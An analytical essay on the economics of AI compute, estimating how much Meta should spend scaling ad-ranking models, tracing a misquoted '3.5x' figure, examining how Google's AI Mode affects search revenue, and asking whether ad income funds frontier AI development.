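The first term is the extra revenue and the second is the cost. The extra revenue from one more dollar of compute is Rk ÷ (C × ln 10), where ln 10 is about 2.3. While C is small, that dollar brings in more than a dollar, so the company should keep spending. As C grows, the return shrinks. Profit is highest when the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar:

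best C = R × k ÷ ln 10

Current spending, C₀, has dropped out, so the best amount depends only on revenue and k.

Suppose k is 0.5%. For Meta, with R at $252 billion, the best amount to spend is about $550 million a year. Another dollar would bring in about $10 if Meta were spending $55 million, but about 10 cents if it were spending $5.5 billion. For a company with $1 billion of revenue, the best amount is about $2 million.

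These figures are illustrative, because nobody outside these companies knows k, and it surely differs between models. The table shows how much the answer depends on k.

| Revenue gain per tenfold increase in compute (k) | Best annual spending, R = $252 billion | Best annual spending, R = $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $55 million | $0.2 million |
| 0.1% | $110 million | $0.4 million |
| 0.5% | $550 million | $2.2 million |
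| 3% | $3.3 billion | $13 million |

Meta's published results are consistent with most of this range. LLaTTE's background model lowers NE in live ranking by roughly 0.05% for each tenfold increase in compute. That is a fifth of the 0.25% that Xiong and colleagues valued at hundreds of millions of dollars, so k would be between 0.02% and 0.09%. Lengthening the histories in the live ranking model lowers NE much more for the same increase in compute, which would put k between 0.1% and 0.4%, but latency limits how far Meta can lengthen them. Both estimates could be too low if the same improvements also help on Instagram, or if advertisers raise their budgets over time.

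A much higher estimate comes from GEM, Meta's large ads model. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Meta doubled the number of chips it used to train GEM and introduced a new sequence model. Together the changes raised conversions on Instagram by a little over 1%. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase. If all of the gain had come from the extra chips and revenue had risen as much as conversions, k would be a little over 3%. Both assumptions overstate k, so the true figure is probably well below 3%.

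Meta may not have a single number for k either. When Eric Sheridan, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, asked how more compute would translate into advertising results, Li replied, "I don't have an extremely precise answer," though she expected the larger models to keep benefiting from more compute. Meta's engineers can forecast prediction error quite well, but several uncertain steps lie between error and revenue.

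The formula also leaves out several things that matter.

- **Serving costs.** It treats compute as a single yearly budget and ignores the way the cost of running a model grows with its use. If a larger model adds one ten-thousandth of a cent to the cost of each of Meta's ranking requests, every trillion requests a day cost an extra $365 million a year. Li said that running models like GEM directly for users would be too expensive, which is why Meta uses them to teach smaller ones.
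- **Revenue taken from rivals.** An A/B test doesn't show where the extra revenue came from. If advertisers move money from Google to Meta because Meta's ads have improved, Meta gains but the industry may not. And if Google is improving too, Meta may have to scale just to keep the revenue it has. A company can therefore have a good reason to spend more than the formula recommends.
- **Gains that last several years.** If Meta pays for an improvement once and benefits for three years, the best amount is three times as high, or about $1.6 billion with k at 0.5%. Some improvements do last, such as a better design. Others need continual spending, because the company has to keep retraining its models as people and products change.

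None of this changes the first conclusion, that a large company can justify far more scaling than a small one. With the same k, Meta's best budget is about 252 times that of a company with $1 billion in revenue. Meta can justify spending that much even if its predictions improve only slightly. Multiplying compute by 252 is about 2.4 tenfold increases, so at a k of 0.5% it would raise revenue by only 1.2%, which for Meta is $3 billion a year. A small company loses little by using a slightly worse model, provided its customers don't leave for a competitor with a better one.

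Ranking gains of this size also can't by themselves justify Meta's capital expenditure, which the company expects to be between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026. Spending $140 billion a year on scaling its ranking models would be the best choice only if each tenfold increase in compute raised ad revenue by about 128%, or by about 43% if every gain lasted three years. No gain in Meta's published results comes close to either figure. The formula doesn't count the cost of running existing products for billions of people, which accounts for some of the spending, but Meta must be counting on other uses for much of the new capacity.

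### How 3.5% became 3.5 times

An error in k causes an equally large error in the estimate of how much to spend. One of the best-known figures for Meta's ads has circulated in a version about 70 times too large.

The correct figure is 3.5%. On January 28, 2026, Li told investors that the improvements to GEM and the new sequence model had together raised ad clicks on Facebook by that much in the fourth quarter of 2025. Meta's *2026: AI Drives Performance* (2026), a post about the same results, gives the same figure.

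Four weeks later, Colette Kress, the finance chief of the chipmaker NVIDIA, cited the result to NVIDIA's own investors. The increase was 3.5 percent, but the corrected transcript of NVIDIA's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) quotes her as describing "a 3.5 increase in ad clicks on Facebook", without a unit. The transcript is not perfectly reliable, since the same sentence has "conversations" instead of "conversions" for Instagram. But the unit is also missing from the English text of another transcript, StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, so Kress may have left it out. The machine translation into Chinese on the same page adds the percent sign.

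Other outlets reported the figure differently. Ehsan's *Nvidia Just Revealed Meta's Secret AI Model Led to 3.5x Increase*, an article on the investment site 24/7 Wall St., quotes Kress as saying "3.5x" and presents the number as something that even Meta had not revealed. The article notes that Meta's ad revenue had not tripled, and suggests that NVIDIA was probably talking about the United States or some narrower part of the business. Meta's own announcement would have resolved the discrepancy. Marketing Dive, a trade publication, slightly understated the increase, reporting it as 3%.

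Kress credited the gains to GEM, whereas Meta had credited GEM and the new sequence model together. Kress said the gains had translated into "meaningful revenue growth" and cited them as an example of the strong returns that encourage NVIDIA's largest customers to spend more. Meta had not said how much revenue the models added. NVIDIA sells the chips that Meta uses to train these models, so it benefits when investors believe that the chips pay for themselves.

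The missing percent sign makes a large difference in the formula for the best amount of compute. Suppose that doubling GEM's chips produced all of the extra clicks and that revenue rose as much as clicks did. If Facebook's ads had really drawn 3.5 times as many clicks, Meta should spend about $910 billion a year on compute for ranking, more than three times its entire ad revenue. For a 3.5% increase, the formula gives about $13 billion. Even that is probably far too high, because the new sequence model contributed to the gain and revenue doesn't rise in proportion to clicks.

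## Do larger models also pay off in search?

Language models have made Google's search results better, but it is much harder to show that they have made search more profitable. The effect on profit depends on what the model does. A model that only interprets queries and helps rank pages leaves the ads where they were, while one that writes the answer itself changes how often people click, how many ads fit on the screen and how much each query costs to serve.

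### Language models that rank pages

Google's early search engine relied heavily on matching words, counting links and applying rules that engineers tuned by hand. This worked badly for unusual queries. In 2015 Google told Bloomberg that it had never seen about 15% of each day's queries before.

Google built RankBrain, a model that turns words into embeddings so that it can treat an unfamiliar phrase like a familiar one with a similar meaning. Bloomberg described a small test in which Google's search engineers looked at pages and guessed which one would rank first. The engineers were right 70% of the time, and RankBrain was right 80% of the time.

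In 2019 Google added BERT, a transformer that considers all the words in a query together, to its search engine. Google's example was a Brazilian asking whether travelers to the United States need a visa. Older systems tended to ignore the word "to" and returned pages for Americans visiting Brazil. Google expected BERT to improve about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Some of the BERT models needed so much computing power that Google used its own AI chips to serve search results for the first time.

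Neither change affected where ads appeared. A person who found the right visa page was more likely to come back and might click on an ad during a later search, but this is a slow and indirect way to earn money.

The financial incentive to improve search may also be weak. In its 2024 monopoly ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cited a 2020 internal Google study, which found that Google could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. Better results therefore probably earned Google little extra. The court took the study as evidence of monopoly power, since dissatisfied users had no alternative they wanted to use. The study was done before chatbots became an alternative to search, and a short study would miss users who leave over several years. Still, it suggests that Google's investment in ranking pages was always harder to justify financially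 than Meta's investment in ranking ads.

Language models have a more direct payoff when they match ads to queries. An advertiser who bids on "trail running shoes" may want to reach someone who types "what should I wear for a muddy half marathon", but a keyword match would miss that query. Google's AI Max feature finds such queries, and in 2025 Google told advertisers they would typically get 14% more conversions at a similar cost per conversion. This is Google's figure for its own product, but the mechanism is the same as at Meta, where better predictions let advertisers buy more of what they want.

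### Do more users make a search engine better?

Search engines learn from clicks. If most people who search for a phrase skip the first result and choose the third, the third probably belongs at the top. A search engine with more users should therefore improve faster, attract still more users, and become hard for rivals to match. The district court found that Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much user data as Google collects in 13 months.

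How much that matters depends on how quickly the benefit of extra data declines. Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi studied this using Yahoo search logs, measuring quality by clicks. Results for a phrase improved as more people searched for it, and improved faster when Yahoo had longer histories of those people. Two search engines with the same number of users could therefore improve at different speeds if one had more data on each user.

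Tobias Klein and colleagues came closer to an experiment by working with Cliqz, a small German search engine, to vary the amount of user data while keeping the algorithm fixed. Cliqz did about as well as much larger rivals on popular queries but worse on rare ones, where a small search engine has few clicks to learn from.

Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found less benefit from data. They studied search engines that changed how long they kept their logs, partly under pressure from regulators, and found little evidence that keeping less history made results less accurate. This fits with the other two studies better than it seems to, because old logs mostly repeat what recent logs show, whereas more users bring in rare queries that the search engine would otherwise never see.

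People also stay with Google for reasons other than quality. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment with desktop users in the United States. Requiring Google users to choose a search engine raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points. But when the team paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, 33% of those who accepted preferred to keep it afterwards. They had apparently thought Bing was worse than it was. The team estimated that correcting such beliefs and removing the obstacles to switching would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points, but their analysis of Microsoft's logs suggested that giving Bing Google's click data would improve its results only modestly.

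Language models may reduce the advantage of having more users, because a model that has learned the language from ordinary text needs fewer clicks to interpret a rare query. In its 2025 ruling on remedies, the district court described RankEmbed, a Google ranking model that gave better results than its predecessors, especially for rare queries, after training on a hundredth of the data. RankEmbed was still trained partly on Google's search logs, so a newcomer couldn't simply copy it. But a rival with few users but a good language model is a more serious threat than it would have been in 2015.

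### When the search engine writes the answer

Google's AI Overviews leave room for ads above and below the summary. In 2025 Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors that AI Overviews earned money at about the same rate as ordinary results. AI Mode, which Google opened to everyone in the United States in May 2025, replaces the results page with a conversation. Schindler's account of AI Mode in October 2026 was quite different from what he had said about AI Overviews.

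The revenue from a search query is

revenue per query = ads shown × chance of a click on each ad × price per click

AI Mode could lower all three. A long answer can leave less room for paid links, and someone who has read a good answer may have no reason to click on one. The price can also fall, because AI Mode queries are on average three times as long as traditional ones, and fewer advertisers may compete for an unusual question than for "running shoes". If each of the three falls by 20%, revenue per query falls by almost half.

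The best-known evidence on clicks comes from the Pew Research Center, which tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. Pew didn't assign summaries at random, and Google shows them more often for questions that a few sentences can answer, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference.

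Montti (2026), in *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks*, reports on a later study that followed more than 1,000 users and also found that Google sent fewer clicks to websites. Google disputes this general picture. It wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that total clicks from its search results to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year. Both could be right if people click less often per search but search more. These clicks are on unpaid links, which matter greatly to publishers but earn Google nothing, so a summary that takes clicks from an encyclopedia doesn't reduce Google's revenue.

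AI answers also cost more to produce. John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told Reuters in 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard search. In late 2024, Google said it had cut the computing cost of an AI answer by 90% in 18 months while doubling the size of the model. The two figures have different baselines, so we can't conclude that an AI answer now costs the same as a standard search. But serving costs now seem to be a smaller problem than revenue.

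### Google's revenue in 2026

Google's search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Forrester's *GenAI Is Rebuilding Search, And Google is Still Winning*. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that it grew by 17% in the second quarter. In July, AdNews' *Google's search advertising shows 'AI is additive'* (2026) cited the second-quarter result as a sign that AI was adding to the business.

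The third quarter was worse. Search revenue rose 12% to $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), though queries were growing faster than at any time in five years. Revenue was almost the same as in the second quarter and about $1.5 billion less than analysts expected.

On the October 28 earnings call, an analyst asked why more queries weren't producing more revenue growth. Schindler replied in part that AI Mode was growing strongly and had "lower monetization" than traditional search. Most headlines focused on this, but he had first named currency movements as the biggest single reason that growth slowed after the second quarter, according to *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search* (Ehsan, 2026). He also mentioned Asian retailers, who had lost business when the European Union ended an exemption for low-value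 parcels, and the World Cup, which had lifted advertising in the second quarter. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, added that growth had picked up in late 2025, which made the comparison harder.

Alphabet's quarterly filing offers some evidence on these explanations. According to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), people clicked on 8% more ads than a year before and the average price per click rose 4%, which together make up the 12%. Over the first nine months, clicks rose 11% and the price also rose 4%. Clicks must therefore have grown by roughly 12% or 13% in the first half of the year, so most of the slowdown was in clicks, not prices.

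This doesn't quite fit the currency explanation. An exchange rate changes how many dollars Google gets for a click that an advertiser pays for in euros, so its effect should show up in the price rather than the number of clicks. Perhaps prices would otherwise have risen faster, which could happen if AI Mode was answering early research questions, whose ads are cheap, and leaving the expensive clicks in ordinary search. The figures are also rounded, they include ads in Gmail, Maps and Google's app store, and Schindler was comparing the third quarter only with the second. Still, one would expect slower growth in clicks if AI answers were reducing the number of ads that people see or click. One would also expect it if Asian retailers were buying fewer ads, so the filing doesn't show how much AI Mode contributed.

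Google also hasn't disclosed how much less an AI Mode query earns, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026). Gadget Hacks, a technology site, notes that Google didn't specify in its earnings remarks whether each follow-up question in AI Mode counts as a separate query. If it does, and someone who used to do one search for a tent now asks four questions before clicking on the same ad, revenue per query falls by three-quarters, even though Google loses only the cost of the extra answers.

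*Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell by 12.6% on October 29, their worst day since the company began trading in 2004. The company lost about $482 billion in market value. A revenue shortfall of $1.5 billion every quarter would take 80 years to add up to that much, so investors were reacting to much more than one quarter's shortfall in search. They may have concluded that search would grow more slowly for years. But profit was also below expectations, partly because of losses on Alphabet's investments, and heavy capital spending had made free cash flow negative, so the fall in market value doesn't measure what AI Mode costs Google.

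The news in November was mostly bad for Google, but there was little evidence behind it. One user reported on October 30 that the AI Mode button had disappeared from the search bar in one browser session. Some outlets treated this as a retreat, though nobody else seems to have reproduced it. On November 20, *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* (Landymore, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that some advertisers were spending less on search. One marketer had cut a client's monthly budget from $2,000 to $500 and moved the money to streaming services and Reddit. This shows how Google could lose advertising revenue, but one small client is not enough to show a trend in a business that still grew by 12%.

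Landymore also emphasizes that search advertising fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time, to 49.7%. The share fell mainly because Alphabet's cloud revenue doubled in a year. If cloud revenue had stayed flat, search advertising would have been about 57% of the total.

### Are the new queries really new?

Google's main reply is that AI Mode brings in searches that people would not otherwise have made. Schindler said that most AI Mode queries are "incremental" in this sense, and that many come from people who are still deciding what to buy. He expects them to earn more as Google adds advertising. Google was already extending ads in AI Mode to 10 more markets (Rijo, 2026, *Google's ad growth slows to 10.5%*) and introducing ads in the United States that appear over several turns of a conversation.

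A new query can't reduce revenue, however little it earns, provided it covers the cost of answering it. Only the queries that replace ordinary searches do that. Suppose a share d of AI Mode queries replaces ordinary searches, and an AI Mode query earns a fraction m of what an ordinary search earns after costs. For every 100 AI Mode queries, Google gains 100 × m and loses 100 × d, measured in ordinary searches. AI Mode therefore adds to profit if

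m > d

If 40% of AI Mode queries replace ordinary searches, AI Mode has to earn at least 40% as much per query as ordinary search for Google to avoid losing revenue. Google can therefore lose revenue even if most AI Mode queries are new. Schindler's two remarks, taken literally, imply that Google had not yet come out ahead. If fewer than half of the queries replace ordinary searches and AI Mode still held revenue down, then m, AI Mode's revenue per query as a fraction of ordinary search's, must be below a half.

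That may be reading too much into an answer on an earnings call. Schindler could have meant only that revenue was growing more slowly than queries, which would be true even if every AI Mode query were new. The rule also holds only if the searches AI Mode replaces bring in average revenue. Google has said that about 80% of searches show no ads at the top of the page. It would lose very little revenue if AI Mode mostly replaced questions about history homework, but a lot for each search like "best car insurance" that AI Mode replaced.

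### Why launch something that earns less?

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why a company with a profitable product may have a weak incentive to invent a better one. Suppose the old product earns $100 million a year and a new one would replace it and earn $120 million. The company would gain only $20 million a year from the invention, while a newcomer with no existing product would gain the full $120 million. Economists call the company's weaker incentive the replacement effect.

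The replacement effect fits Google's early behavior quite well. Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and the company had capable chatbots before ChatGPT appeared, but it didn't show AI answers to ordinary searchers until after OpenAI and Microsoft had released theirs. The replacement effect can't fully explain the delay, because Google also worried that a chatbot's false answers would hurt its reputation.

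Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made the opposing argument in 1982, pointing out that the incumbent may not be able to keep its $100 million. Suppose a patent for a rival product is for sale. If the incumbent buys the patent, it keeps earning $100 million. If a newcomer buys it, the two compete on price, and the incumbent earns $40 million and the newcomer $30 million. The newcomer will therefore pay at most $30 million a year for the patent, while the incumbent will pay up to $60 million, the amount it would otherwise lose. The incumbent may even buy the patent and leave it unused.

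Arrow assumes that the incumbent keeps its old profit if it does nothing, while Gilbert and Newbery assume that it loses much of that profit to another firm.

Whether Google should launch AI answers depends on the same difference. Google's search revenue in 2024 was about $198 billion, and it reported more than 5 trillion searches a year, so an average search brought in at most about 4 cents. In a simplified example, a person makes 100 searches a month, each earning 4 cents after costs, and 30 of them are questions an AI could answer directly. If an AI answer brings in 2 cents of advertising and costs half a cent more to serve, it earns 1.5 cents.

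| Google's monthly profit from this person | No rival offers AI answers | A rival takes the 30 questions unless Google answers them |
|---|---|---|
| Google keeps ordinary search only | $4.00 | $2.80 |
| Google launches AI answers | $3.25 | $3.25 |

Launching AI answers costs Google 75 cents a month if it has no rival, but earns it an extra 45 cents if it has one, even though each AI answer makes less than half as much as the search it replaces. Even if Google kept only 10 of the 30 questions, it would make $2.95 instead of $2.80.

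Google can't be sure that the rival will succeed. With these numbers, it should launch if the chance of losing the 30 questions is above 62.5%, assuming that launching would keep all of them. But people who get used to a chatbot may move some of their other searches to it too. The Bing experiment suggests this, since a third of the people paid to try Bing wanted to keep using it. If losing the 30 questions also meant losing 20 ordinary searches, the threshold would fall to 37.5%.

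Gilbert and Newbery's argument fits this market imperfectly. A patent holder can keep rivals out, but Google can't stop people from using ChatGPT by offering AI Mode. It can only hope to keep some of its users, and it has to keep spending money to do so. Jennifer Reinganum also showed in 1983 that Arrow's result can still hold when nobody knows how soon an invention will arrive. The incumbent earns money from the old product while it waits, so it has less reason to hurry than a challenger does. This probably described Google better in 2021 than it does now, when many people use rival products.

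The example also shows why A/B tests are less helpful here than in ad ranking. Suppose Google gave AI answers to half its users for a month. The other half would mostly keep searching as usual, because habits take longer than a month to change. The test would show profit of $3.25 with AI answers and $4.00 without them, and a manager who relied on it would cancel the product. But the benefit comes from keeping users who would otherwise leave over the next several years, which a short experiment can't measure.

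Meta can estimate, at least roughly, how much revenue a larger ad ranking model adds. But when Google uses a larger model to write answers, much of the return comes from keeping revenue it already had, and the amount depends on how good its rivals' answers are. If Google and a rival improve equally, neither may gain users, though either would lose some if only the other improved. That makes it hard for Google to know when it has spent enough.

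AI answers could still become a source of growth. If the person in the example also asked 30 new questions a month because the answers were useful, Google would break even once each answer earned 2 cents after costs instead of 1.5, even if it had no rivals. Google is expanding the ads in AI Mode to try to reach that point. It doesn't publish what an AI Mode query earns, so outsiders will have to judge its progress from total search revenue.

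## Does this income pay for general AI development?

Advertising pays for most of Meta's work on general AI and a large share of Google's. This money funds frontier models both directly and through chips that the companies first wanted for their products. Some research is also useful for both the products and the models. But both companies now spend more cash than their businesses bring in, and OpenAI and Anthropic built frontier models without a large search engine or feed.

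### How far the cash goes

About 98% of Meta's revenue comes from ads, so almost everything it builds depends on them. In the third quarter of 2026, capital expenditure was $34.9 billion at Meta (Gerut, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, 2026) and $51.4 billion at Alphabet (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026). Both companies spent more than the cash their operations brought in.

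| Third quarter, billions of dollars | Meta, 2025 | Meta, 2026 | Alphabet, 2025 | Alphabet, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 30.0 | 32.8 | 48.4 | 42.3 |
| Capital expenditure | 19.4 | 34.9 | 24.0 | 51.4 |
| Free cash flow | 10.6 | −2.1 | 24.5 | −9.1 |

A company can make a profit while its free cash flow is negative, as Alphabet did in the same three months, when its profit was $26 billion. This can happen because a company pays for a data center up front but spreads the cost over many years in its accounts. It still has to cover the cash shortfall by using savings, borrowing or selling shares.

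Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion during the quarter and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. Together, these came to more than four times the shortfall, so it was also raising money for later. Rijo calculates that Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter of 2026 to meet its plan for the year. In an article on Google's ad clicks, Rijo also noted that Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031.

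The quarter makes Alphabet's position look worse than it is. Changes in items such as unpaid customer bills, taxes and inventory used up $17.4 billion of cash. Without them, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. Over the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet's operations brought in $127 billion in cash, enough to cover about 96% of its $132 billion capital expenditure.

Cash from Meta's operations covered 94% of its capital expenditure in the third quarter. Meta also took a charge of about $10 billion for a legal settlement over teenagers' safety, but it will pay the states over the next decade, so the settlement probably reduced profit much more than cash. Cash from operations rose by almost $3 billion from a year earlier, but capital expenditure rose by $15.5 billion, so free cash flow fell.

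Meta has borrowed heavily to prepare for this. Its debt was $28.8 billion in September 2025, according to its *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), and $83.7 billion nine months later, according to its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Much of the borrowed money was still unspent, since Meta's cash and securities had also roughly doubled, to $90.3 billion. Meta has also agreed to develop a data center in Texas with the investment company BlackRock, and it plans to sell a new class of non-voting stock. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) describes the stock sale as a way to raise cash while protecting chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's control of the company.

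Ad income no longer pays for all of Meta's build-out directly, but it makes the rest cheaper to finance. Lenders expect Meta to repay them from future income, and so far nearly all of its income comes from ads. Susan Li told investors that the company's strong balance sheet lets it raise money from many kinds of lenders and investors. A startup with the same plans and no profits would probably have to offer investors much more in return.

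Some of Meta's advertising income also goes to other AI developers, because Meta's staff use their models. Li named the cost of AI tokens from outside suppliers as one of the main reasons Meta's expenses grew in the second quarter of 2026.

### Chips ordered for Reels

Meta's best-documented case of hardware moving from recommender systems to general AI began with a shortage. In the 2024 interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Zuckerberg how Meta had known to buy so many of NVIDIA's H100 chips, apparently in 2022, when investors were already unhappy about its spending. Zuckerberg said it was because of Reels, Meta's short videos.

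Facebook and Instagram had mostly ranked posts from people and pages that a user already followed. For Reels, Meta started recommending videos from strangers, so the number of posts it could choose from for each user rose from thousands to hundreds of millions. Training models to do this required more GPUs, the chips that companies use for most AI work, and Meta didn't have enough of them to catch up with TikTok as fast as Zuckerberg wanted. He decided to order twice as many as Reels and the feeds needed.

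By the time of the interview, Meta had built two clusters of 22,000 to 24,000 GPUs each for its largest models, and its GPUs were training the biggest Llama 3 model. Meta expected to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, or the equivalent of 600,000 including its other chips, according to Fortune (2024). The two clusters would be about 13% of those 350,000 H100s. Zuckerberg said that much of Meta's computing went to training the models behind Reels and the feeds, and that serving billions of users took much more.

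Reels justified only half of the order. The other half was for something Zuckerberg couldn't yet identify, though he guessed at the time that it would involve recommending content. According to Fortune, Jerome Pesenti, Meta's head of AI until the summer of 2022, had dismissed artificial general intelligence as "technobabble". It therefore seems unlikely that Meta was using Reels as cover for a plan to build general AI.

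Zuckerberg told this story two years later, when the purchase looked clever, though he also said Meta made it because it was behind. If Meta hadn't ordered the extra chips, it could have bought them after ChatGPT appeared, as other companies did. The H100 was in short supply by then, so ordering early for Reels probably gave Llama a head start of some months.

### Chips built for voice search

Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), also began with a product. According to a 2017 paper by Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google, the company projected in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day and Google recognized their speech with neural networks, it would need to double the computing capacity of its data centers. Doing this with ordinary processors would have been very expensive, so Google designed a chip almost entirely for neural network arithmetic.

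The first TPU, which Google began using in 2015, could run models but not train them. Jouppi and colleagues measured its performance on six applications, including RankBrain, the model that helped Google interpret unfamiliar search queries. Later versions could also train models, and Google now trains Gemini on them.

Google's motive was a little different from Meta's. It expected a popular feature to become too expensive, and a cheaper chip would save money even if the feature earned nothing extra. Only a company with an enormous number of users can justify designing a chip for this reason. If a new chip saves a hundredth of a cent per query, a company with 5 trillion queries a year saves $500 million, while one with 5 billion saves $500,000.

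Google designed the TPU to keep voice search affordable and has since turned it into a separate business. By early 2026, it was offering the seventh generation to cloud customers. It has also begun to sell complete TPU systems. Sundar Pichai said in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) that Google's AI chips serve "the leading frontier AI labs". These labs include rivals that use TPUs to train and run their own models.

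### Research that serves both

Methods and models also pass between language modeling and ranking. The transformer was first developed to translate text. In October 2025, Zuckerberg said that "three giant transformers" were running recommendations on Facebook, on Instagram and in ads. He wanted to merge them into one.

Trained language models now also help rank content and ads. Meta already used LLaMA embeddings in ad ranking, and by July 2026 it was using a language model to label every public Reels and feed post on Instagram by topic, tone and other qualities. It had also begun to use Muse, its newer family of general models, to classify and summarize videos. In ads, Meta introduced a system that uses language models to predict the best ad for a person instead of scoring every possible ad separately. Early pilots that used language models to infer users' preferences raised one kind of conversion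 on Instagram by 1%.

Google uses Gemini in a similar way. Schindler said in February 2026 that almost every month for two years, Google had launched a Gemini-based improvement to how it understands queries. These improvements help Google match ads to long searches, which had been hard to earn money from.

In these examples, the technology mostly moves from general AI to advertising. This gives Google and Meta a commercial reason to do general AI research, because any improvement can also raise the value of their very large ads businesses. A company that sold only a chatbot would not have this second use for the research.

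But that isn't a reason to build the best model in the world. A model can tell that a video is about trail running without being able to prove theorems, and Meta could rent such a model or download one for free. Li seemed to accept part of this in July 2026, when she said that Meta's huge number of users would let it offer valuable AI products whether or not its models were at the frontier, though she expected frontier models to open new markets.

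Zuckerberg's 2024 argument for building general AI was based on chat products and had little to do with ranking. Meta had given coding low priority in Llama 2 because it expected few people to ask for code in WhatsApp. It then found that training on code helped a model reason about other subjects. An AI that talks to a shop's customers has to work out what they want over several messages, and Zuckerberg concluded that a rival with better reasoning would make Meta's chatbot look "lame".

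### Who gets the new chips?

Neither company reports its capital expenditure by use. Meta's executives have come closest to describing the division, though without percentages.

On a call in October 2025, Li divided the expected growth in 2026 capital expenditure among Meta Superintelligence Labs (the company's frontier lab), AI for the core business, and everything else. She said that all three were growing, but that the lab's needs were growing the most. Zuckerberg said on the same call that a larger investment would go primarily to AI research and new AI products. In July 2026 he said that "a substantial amount of the compute" went to training models "to be a leading lab". The rest was for other uses, including ad ranking, business agents and selling access to Meta's models.

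Zuckerberg also said in 2025 that the apps and the ads business were "compute-starved", because Meta was using so many of its resources for future projects. More compute there would be profitable, in his view. If so, Meta was turning down profitable uses of chips in advertising so that its frontier lab could have them. The returns from ranking then can't be what decides how many chips Meta buys, since the lab comes first. (It is also what one would expect an executive to say to investors who are worried about too many chips.)

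Ranking gains may explain more of the spending than the calculation of the best amount to spend suggested, which supported at most a few billion dollars a year for scaling ranking models. In July 2026 Meta reported that its newer models of users' interests, together with GEM and its sequence models, had raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions by 15.7%. A 15.7% rise in all of Meta's ad revenue would be about $40 billion a year, which is large even compared with its capital budget of about $140 billion. The actual gain must be much smaller, because the figure covers only Facebook and conversions rise faster than revenue. Meta also didn't say how long the improvement took or how much compute it used.

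Alphabet said in February 2026 that its spending supports Google DeepMind's frontier models, its consumer and advertising products, its cloud customers, and other ventures such as the Waymo robotaxi business, but it did not give the amount for each. It said that about 60% of its technical investment went on servers and 40% on data centers and networking. This split doesn't show how much was spent on general AI development, because the same server can be used to rank ads and to train Gemini.

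In the third quarter of 2026, Google Services, which includes search and YouTube, had an operating income of $39.2 billion, and Google Cloud had $11.1 billion. Alphabet as a whole had only $40.6 billion, so about $9.7 billion of costs fell outside those two businesses. According to Alphabet's annual reports, these costs include shared AI research, such as the development of its general models. They also include Waymo's losses and some legal costs, so the total only suggests the scale of the research spending. Advertising can easily support costs of this size, which are about a quarter of Google Services' operating income, but Alphabet spends much more on data centers.

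### Income from cloud and subscriptions

Google Cloud rents out computing power and sells AI models to businesses. Its revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Xinhua reported, and its operating income tripled. Cloud revenue grew by about $15.6 billion from a year earlier, while search revenue grew by about $6.8 billion.

Alphabet's cloud business gives it a reason to build data centers that is unrelated to ads. At the end of 2025, its cloud customers had signed contracts for $240 billion of future business. With orders that large, Alphabet would build more data centers even if its ranking models had stopped improving. Cloud growth rose from 48% at the end of 2025 to 82% in the second quarter of 2026 and then to 103%, and Alphabet's capital expenditure grew quickly over the same period.

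Advertising still brings in far more profit than Google Cloud. Google Services, which includes advertising, made about three and a half times as much profit as Google Cloud, though part of that came from subscriptions and devices. Alphabet had 325 million paid subscriptions at the start of 2026 and said that demand for AI plans was helping some of them grow. It had also sold more than 8 million seats for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses, and its coding tool Antigravity had 1.5 million weekly users two months after launch.

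Meta's frontier lab currently depends on advertising far more than Google's does, because Meta has much less other income. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's apps earned $59.4 billion from ads and $1 billion from everything else, mostly subscriptions and paid messaging on WhatsApp. Meta has started to sell access to Muse models and plans to sell coding tools.

Many of the other large spenders depend much less on income from search and feeds. Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, expected technology companies' capital expenditure to reach $790 billion in 2026, according to Gerut. Meta and Alphabet account for roughly $340 billion of that, or a little over 40%. Much of the rest comes from companies such as Microsoft, which earns most of its money from software and cloud computing. A large AI build-out would still have happened without profits from search and feeds.

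### Labs without a search engine or a feed

OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest evidence that a company doesn't need this income to reach the frontier. They paid for their early models with investors' money, and later also drew on subscriptions and sales to businesses. Microsoft had provided OpenAI with almost $14 billion by late 2024, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, had one of the three highest-ranked models within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra concluded that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market.

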